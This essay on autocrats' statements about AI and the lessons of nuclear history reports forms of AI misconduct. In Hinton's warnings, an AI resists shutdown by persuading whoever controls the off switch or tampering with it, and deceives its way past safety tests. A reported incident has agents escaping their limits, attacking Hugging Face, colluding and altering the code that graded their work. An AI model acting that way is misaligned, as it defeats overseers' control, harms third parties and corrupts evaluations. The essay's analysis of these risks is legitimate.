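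On 1 October 2026, Putin called "digital totalitarianism" inhumane and a dead end, according to Moskva 24's *Путин назвал "цифровой тоталитаризм" при развитии ИИ антигуманным, мрачным и тупиковым* (2026). Russian police have used facial recognition to find and detain protesters in Moscow, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia over the practice in 2023.

Putin's fullest recent remarks came on 26 November 2026, at a conference held by Sber, Russia's largest bank. He said that AI had reached a "qualitatively different level of autonomy", because agents now plan their own work, connect to other devices and correct their own mistakes (RIA Novosti's *ИИ вышел на качественно иной уровень автономности, заявил Путин* (2026)). Life.ru's *Путин призвал установить ограничения на самостоятельные действия ИИ-агентов* (2026) reported that he wanted Russia to define which actions AI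 may not take without a human. Such rules could become a safeguard against loss of control, but so far he has only asked for them.

Putin was more specific about foreigners, warning that someone abroad could press a button and stop Russian systems from working, or secretly use the software for other purposes (Kommersant, *Путин*, 2026). He reminded the audience that foreign partners had "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult position. He also feared that models trained on foreign values would quietly shape how millions of Russians think. He proposed that Russia build its own models and set its own standards for their safety and behavior.

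Putin also acknowledged that AI could become a more powerful weapon and that incidents involving it were increasing. But he opposed "excessive prohibitions" and said blocking the technology was impossible, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). He ordered the development of nuclear power plants to supply AI, and warned that banks lending to giant computing projects might lose their money. The passages that state media chose to report contain no warning of mass death or lasting loss of human control. But Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, saw the apocalypse approaching in the development of AI, according to a headline that day on the site that published RBC's *Путин напомнил о «черном октябре», говоря о регулировании ИИ* (2026).

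Russia's conduct in Ukraine fits Putin's opposition to bans. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that uses AI to search for and select targets by itself.

### Kim's military program

State media have reported Kim's interest in AI almost entirely in connection with weapons. AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026) gives the sequence:

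| Date | What Kim did |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ordered mass production of drones that explode on their targets |
| March 2025 | Watched tests of versions equipped with AI |
| September 2025 | Called AI a top priority in modernizing weapons |
| October 2026 | Demanded "absolute superiority" in drones and advanced AI in unmanned weapons |

The October 2026 remarks came at an exhibition where North Korean forces attacked mock targets resembling South Korean howitzers and American tanks. The forces also displayed a 600mm rocket launcher that North Korea says can carry tactical nuclear warheads. Kim has practical reasons for this program, because small drones are cheap and his troops have seen how well they work in the war against Ukraine.

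None of these reports quotes Kim on AI catastrophe or loss of control, but North Korean state media publish only what suits him, so this does not reveal his private views. He has taken no part in the understandings between China and the United States, and his 2022 law still provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers his command system. The law does not hand the decision to AI as long as North Korean officers would have to carry out the strike. But a ruler who feared machines making such decisions would have good reason to avoid the word "automatic".

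### How much the statements reveal

In the nuclear cases, leaders' reassuring statements were a poor guide to what they did. Mao signed a call to ban nuclear weapons while he was trying to build them, and Kim Jong-il tested one after a book from his state publisher reported that he thought them useless. Xi calls for human control, but he could likewise be making a determined effort to build the most powerful AI in the world.

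Leaders' alarming statements can also be a poor guide to how they will act. Mao talked casually about nuclear war but behaved more cautiously once he thought a Soviet attack was coming. Kim's enthusiasm for AI weapons therefore does not prove that he would trust them with a decision that might end his rule.

A leader's statements can still change what his government does, whether or not he believes them. Triolo notes that Chinese officials learn from Politburo sessions what Xi wants. An official who hears him mention loss of control has a reason to fund research on it or write a rule about it. Such rules would be better evidence of Xi's priorities if they put China at a disadvantage, for example if regulators held back a leading Chinese model because they doubted anyone could stop it, while American companies kept releasing theirs.

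## How far nuclear history carries over to AI

Autocrats' statements about AI reveal little about what they will do, so several writers have looked to nuclear and Cold War history instead. Some think autocracies will hide AI dangers until they become disasters, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. Others think every ruler will fear losing control of AI, as both superpowers feared nuclear war. Both arguments are partly right. But Khrushchev and Mao became careful only after taking a large risk, and with AI it may be too late by then.

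*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz has no category for whether dictators behave differently from elected leaders, and the writers who predict what autocrats will do have mostly argued from a few chosen examples.

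### Chernobyl and hidden disasters

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley (2023) point out that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War was an accident at a power station, and they argue that AI accidents are now most dangerous in China. Their examples include the creation of new pathogens and the hacking of electricity grids.

Drexel and Kelley, who worked at CNAS, think censorship makes such disasters more likely. If people never hear about an accident, they can't demand safer rules, a problem Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. Officials also hide bad news from their superiors to protect their careers, so a small failure can grow before anyone powerful learns of it. Because China is trying to overtake the United States, Drexel and Kelley expect it to accept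 more risk than a country already in the lead. Khrushchev's gamble in Cuba fits this pattern, since he was partly trying to catch up with the Americans.

The Chernobyl reactor, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. The operators made serious mistakes, but the reactor also had a design flaw. Inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly speed up the reaction. Soviet engineers had noticed this at another plant in 1983, yet nobody made sure that the operators at Chernobyl understood it. The government told the public nothing until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, waited until 14 May to speak about it on television. Drexel and Kelley put the radiation released at 400 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and cite estimates of early deaths ranging from hundreds to tens of thousands.

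The secrecy before the explosion is a more useful warning for AI than the cover-up afterwards. An engineer who found that a model could pass its safety tests by deception might keep quiet, or his superiors might not tell other laboratories. Similarly, warnings that Cuba's palm trees would not hide the Soviet missiles failed to reach Khrushchev.

But the Soviet government learned something from Chernobyl. That August it gave foreign experts a long account of the accident, though it blamed the operators more than the design, and engineers later modified the other reactors of the same type. Democracies hide things too, and after the Fukushima accident in 2011 the Japanese operator avoided the word "meltdown" for about two months. The difference is that Japan's parliament set up its own inquiry, which concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had grown too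 close to the company.

The claim that China is careless about AI itself is weaker. Drexel and Kelley cite a 2022 survey in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. Decades of rapid growth could explain that optimism just as well as censorship. Drexel and Kelley acknowledge that China had been more willing to regulate AI, but argue that its rules mainly protect the party. Fifteen months later, Sheehan found in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that AI safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities, although it was still tied to competition with other countries.

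### Hinton's argument from shared fear

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, draws a more hopeful lesson from the Cold War. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview, he recalls that the Soviet Union and the United States worked together to prevent a nuclear war, and argues that China, the United States and smaller countries could do the same to prevent an AI takeover. His argument rests on self-interest, because an AI system that seized power would take it from every government, including the one that built it. According to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025), Hinton suggested in Shanghai in July 2025 that governments might keep secret what makes AI more capable but should be willing to share what makes it safe.

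Nuclear history suggests that safety methods are hard to share. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing a method for controlling an AI model may likewise reveal how the model works.

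Fear alone did not make Cold War leaders careful. Khrushchev dreaded nuclear war but still knowingly risked one over Berlin. The superpowers set up a hotline and signed the test ban treaty in 1963, after the Cuban crisis frightened them both. If AI follows the same pattern, rulers may cooperate only after a bad scare.

Hinton does not want to copy nuclear disarmament. When Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested a worldwide treaty, Hinton answered that AI has too many good uses for anyone to stop it. He added that nobody could monitor other countries' work without access to all their servers.

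### The reply that autocrats will cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China's government to sign limits on AI and then ignore them, while American law forces American companies to comply. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think verification is impossible, because the same model can do legal work, phishing and protein design, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart.

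The Soviet Union's record of keeping arms control agreements is mixed. In 1972 it signed a ban on biological weapons that provided for no inspections, then secretly built a huge program to make them. But under a 1987 treaty it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles while American inspectors watched. Soviet leaders were thus more likely to keep a promise that others could check.

Computer chips may be the easiest part of AI to check. Hatz cites a study by Baker, who argues that verification could become as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and counting them would not stop someone from copying a trained model. Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips altogether. They admit that some chips get past current controls, and their approach also requires governments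 to track hardware.

### Accidents and early warnings

A nuclear war normally starts with a leader's order, so a frightened leader can avoid one by not giving it. People could lose control of an AI system even if nobody wanted to. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's warning that an AI might adopt subgoals, or steps it works out for itself, that lead it to get rid of people. Hinton told One Decision that a system with the goal of travelling from Britain to North America would work out that it had to reach an airport. A more capable system might also work out that it could finish its task more reliably if nobody could switch it off.

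Chernobyl is the closest guide to an unintended AI failure. Within the nuclear crises, the closest parallel is the apparent near-launch on the submarine B-59 in 1962. By contrast, a ruler who considered deliberately using AI to make a biological weapon would face a choice much like a nuclear one, and fear of the consequences could still stop him.

Rulers also understood the nuclear danger more clearly than they can understand the danger from AI. After Hiroshima, they knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hinton has put the chance that it wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said this figure was "not grounded on science". An autocrat who dislikes Hinton's warning can easily find advisers who agree with Huang.

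The best precedent for this uncertainty is the period between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic test in 1945. Hatz describes Katja Grace's study of the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade other scientists to keep fission research secret and had limited success at best. Szilard also helped write Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, and the United States went on to build one. Warnings that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful may likewise make a ruler want it more.

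### What the ruler himself would lose

Nuclear war threatened rulers personally, and Mao left Beijing in 1969 because he feared an attack. An AI takeover would also remove a ruler from power and perhaps kill him. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to hand over major decisions. As evidence, it cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System", which concentrates command of the armed forces under Xi.

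A personalist ruler may well keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons for himself, but he could still lose control to AI by delegating smaller decisions. He might let AI systems choose which intelligence reports reach him, write the army's software and watch his officials. A personalist ruler may find this especially tempting because he fears plots, and a machine may seem safer to him than a general.

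Other AI catastrophes might not threaten the ruler. An engineered disease could kill millions while he stayed safe and in power. The closest guide to his behavior in that case is the Great Leap famine, which Mao was slow to end. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to conflict, raises the related problem that a leader might choose war because it would benefit him personally. Hinton's appeal to self-interest is therefore strongest for a complete AI takeover and much weaker for mass death that leaves the government in power.

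### Time to retreat

In 1962 Khrushchev could order his missiles in Cuba dismantled and shipped home within days of deciding that they were not worth a war. A ruler could also order a laboratory to stop training a dangerous AI model, if he heard about the danger in time, but he could not get the model back once somebody had copied or published it.

Hinton doubts that even an off switch would work. In 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview on the American television program *Firing Line*, he says that a superintelligent AI could persuade the person in charge of the switch not to use it. He told One Decision that it might also interfere with the mechanism. Both would require abilities that AI may not have for some time, whereas people can already copy models.

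The rulers in the nuclear cases relied heavily on being able to retreat. Mao misjudged his opponents in 1958 and 1969, and Khrushchev misjudged his over Berlin and Cuba, but each time they had days or months to back away. A ruler who took the same approach to AI might discover his mistake too late to correct it, and no nuclear crisis shows how he would behave then. Chernobyl is again a closer comparison, because nobody could reverse the release of fallout.

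### Threats from rivals

During a nuclear crisis, the other side's weapons give a leader a strong reason to be careful. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, one speaker notes that the only atomic attacks happened while the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. This suggests that a one-sided lead in AI could be dangerous. But it is a single example, and the United States did not use the bomb again in the four remaining years of its monopoly.

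No rival will retaliate because a laboratory has skipped a safety test, and a close rival makes skipping it more tempting. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by being able to attack each other's AI infrastructure. The nearest precedent is the danger of an American or Soviet attack on China's nuclear program. Mao knew of this danger in 1964 and chose to test his bomb soon rather than wait. A ruler who feared sabotage of his data centres might hide them and also speed up his AI program.

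### Companies and the price of restraint

Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims controlled their nuclear programs through the state. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a ruler may know less about the most powerful models than Khrushchev knew about his missiles. In this respect, nuclear power is a closer comparison than nuclear weapons. Hatz describes proposals to borrow a rule from that industry and require AI developers to show that their risks stay below a limit set in advance. The rule needs a regulator who can refuse permission, and Chernobyl shows what can happen when the state designs, runs and inspects the reactors itself.

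An autocrat can at least stop a company quickly. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was to begin. But the company's founder had just criticized the regulators in public, so the case is evidence that the government can act fast, not that it would do so for the sake of safety.

States would also give up more by holding back AI than by limiting nuclear weapons. A state with enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack loses little by not building more, and the 1963 test ban let both superpowers keep testing underground. Holding back AI could mean giving up medical advances and economic growth as well as military power.

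The closest nuclear episode is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous atomic work under international control. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty later succeeded because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and gained from stopping the spread of the bomb.

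China's position in AI today resembles the Soviet Union's position in nuclear weapons in 1946. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety with American officials until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips, according to *MAD problem*. In the same article, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior power. A Chinese leader might therefore reject limits on AI because he distrusts the United States, even if he fears the technology.

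### Accidents and policy disasters as precedents

Accidents and policy disasters are better precedents than nuclear crises for the period before an AI catastrophe, when engineers or local officials may know about a danger unknown to the ruler. But Drexel and Kelley's main examples are weaker evidence about personalist rule than one might expect.

| Disaster | Leader at the time | What went wrong with the information |
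|---|---|---|
| Great Leap famine, 1959–61 | Mao, who punished critics | Officials covered up the early signs |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Gorbachev, who shared power with a Politburo | Operators did not understand the flaw; the public heard late |
| Contaminated blood in China, 1990s | Jiang Zemin, under collective leadership | Local officials suppressed reports for years while at least a million people caught HIV |
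| SARS, 2002–03 | Jiang, then Hu Jintao, under collective leadership | The government hid the outbreak for about four months |
| COVID-19, 2019–20 | Xi, with much more personal power | The government took weeks to acknowledge that people were infecting each other |

Colleagues could constrain the leader in three of the five cases. Censorship and officials' fear for their careers caused much of the damage, and neither requires a personalist ruler. Better equipment does not necessarily solve the problem. After SARS, China spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, and Drexel and Kelley argue that the government still handled COVID-19 in a similar way. A system for detecting dangerous AI models could fail in the same way if officials were afraid to report its results.

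Drexel and Kelley chose cases that had already become disasters, so their list leaves out accidents that officials reported and contained. Governments could also learn from these disasters. Five months after Chernobyl, they agreed on a convention requiring them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. In the interview that Constantin describes, Hinton said of AI, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." Rulers would therefore have to learn from smaller failures before a takeover happened.

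In October 2026, Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global organization that would decide how securely developers must contain models capable of hacking, and would record any escapes. An autocrat would give up much less by recording failures than by halting AI development, but his officials would have to be willing to admit the failures.

### Democracies in the race

In one of the clearest AI accidents so far, AI agents escaped the limits set by OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton, apparently describing this incident in the *Firing Line* interview, says that the agents colluded and tried to find and change the code that graded their work. He also calls American AI almost entirely unregulated and says it is absurd to let the companies police themselves. A Chinese news site, which has reason to favor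 China, headlined the translation with the claim that China understands AI much more deeply than the American government does.

American companies also cite China as a reason not to slow down. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic warns of the dangers of its own technology but argues that it should keep developing it in case China gets ahead. Hinton is not convinced and wants everyone to slow down. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to go as fast as possible. If Chinese leaders reason as Dodge and Hochberg do, the two countries will race even if neither has a reckless ruler.

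Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an "entente" of democracies to lead in AI. A writer in Current Affairs compares this with the alliances before 1914, which turned a local conflict into a world war. The Manhattan Project is a closer precedent for a technology race. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1944, American intelligence had evidence that Germany was not close to building one, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience.

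People in democracies can still warn the public more freely than people in autocracies. Hinton left Google partly to talk about the risks of AI, and a Chinese researcher who criticized his government's AI policy would be in much more danger. But public warnings do not always change what people do. Kennedy reports that investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares in 2026 even though Amodei had said superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity.
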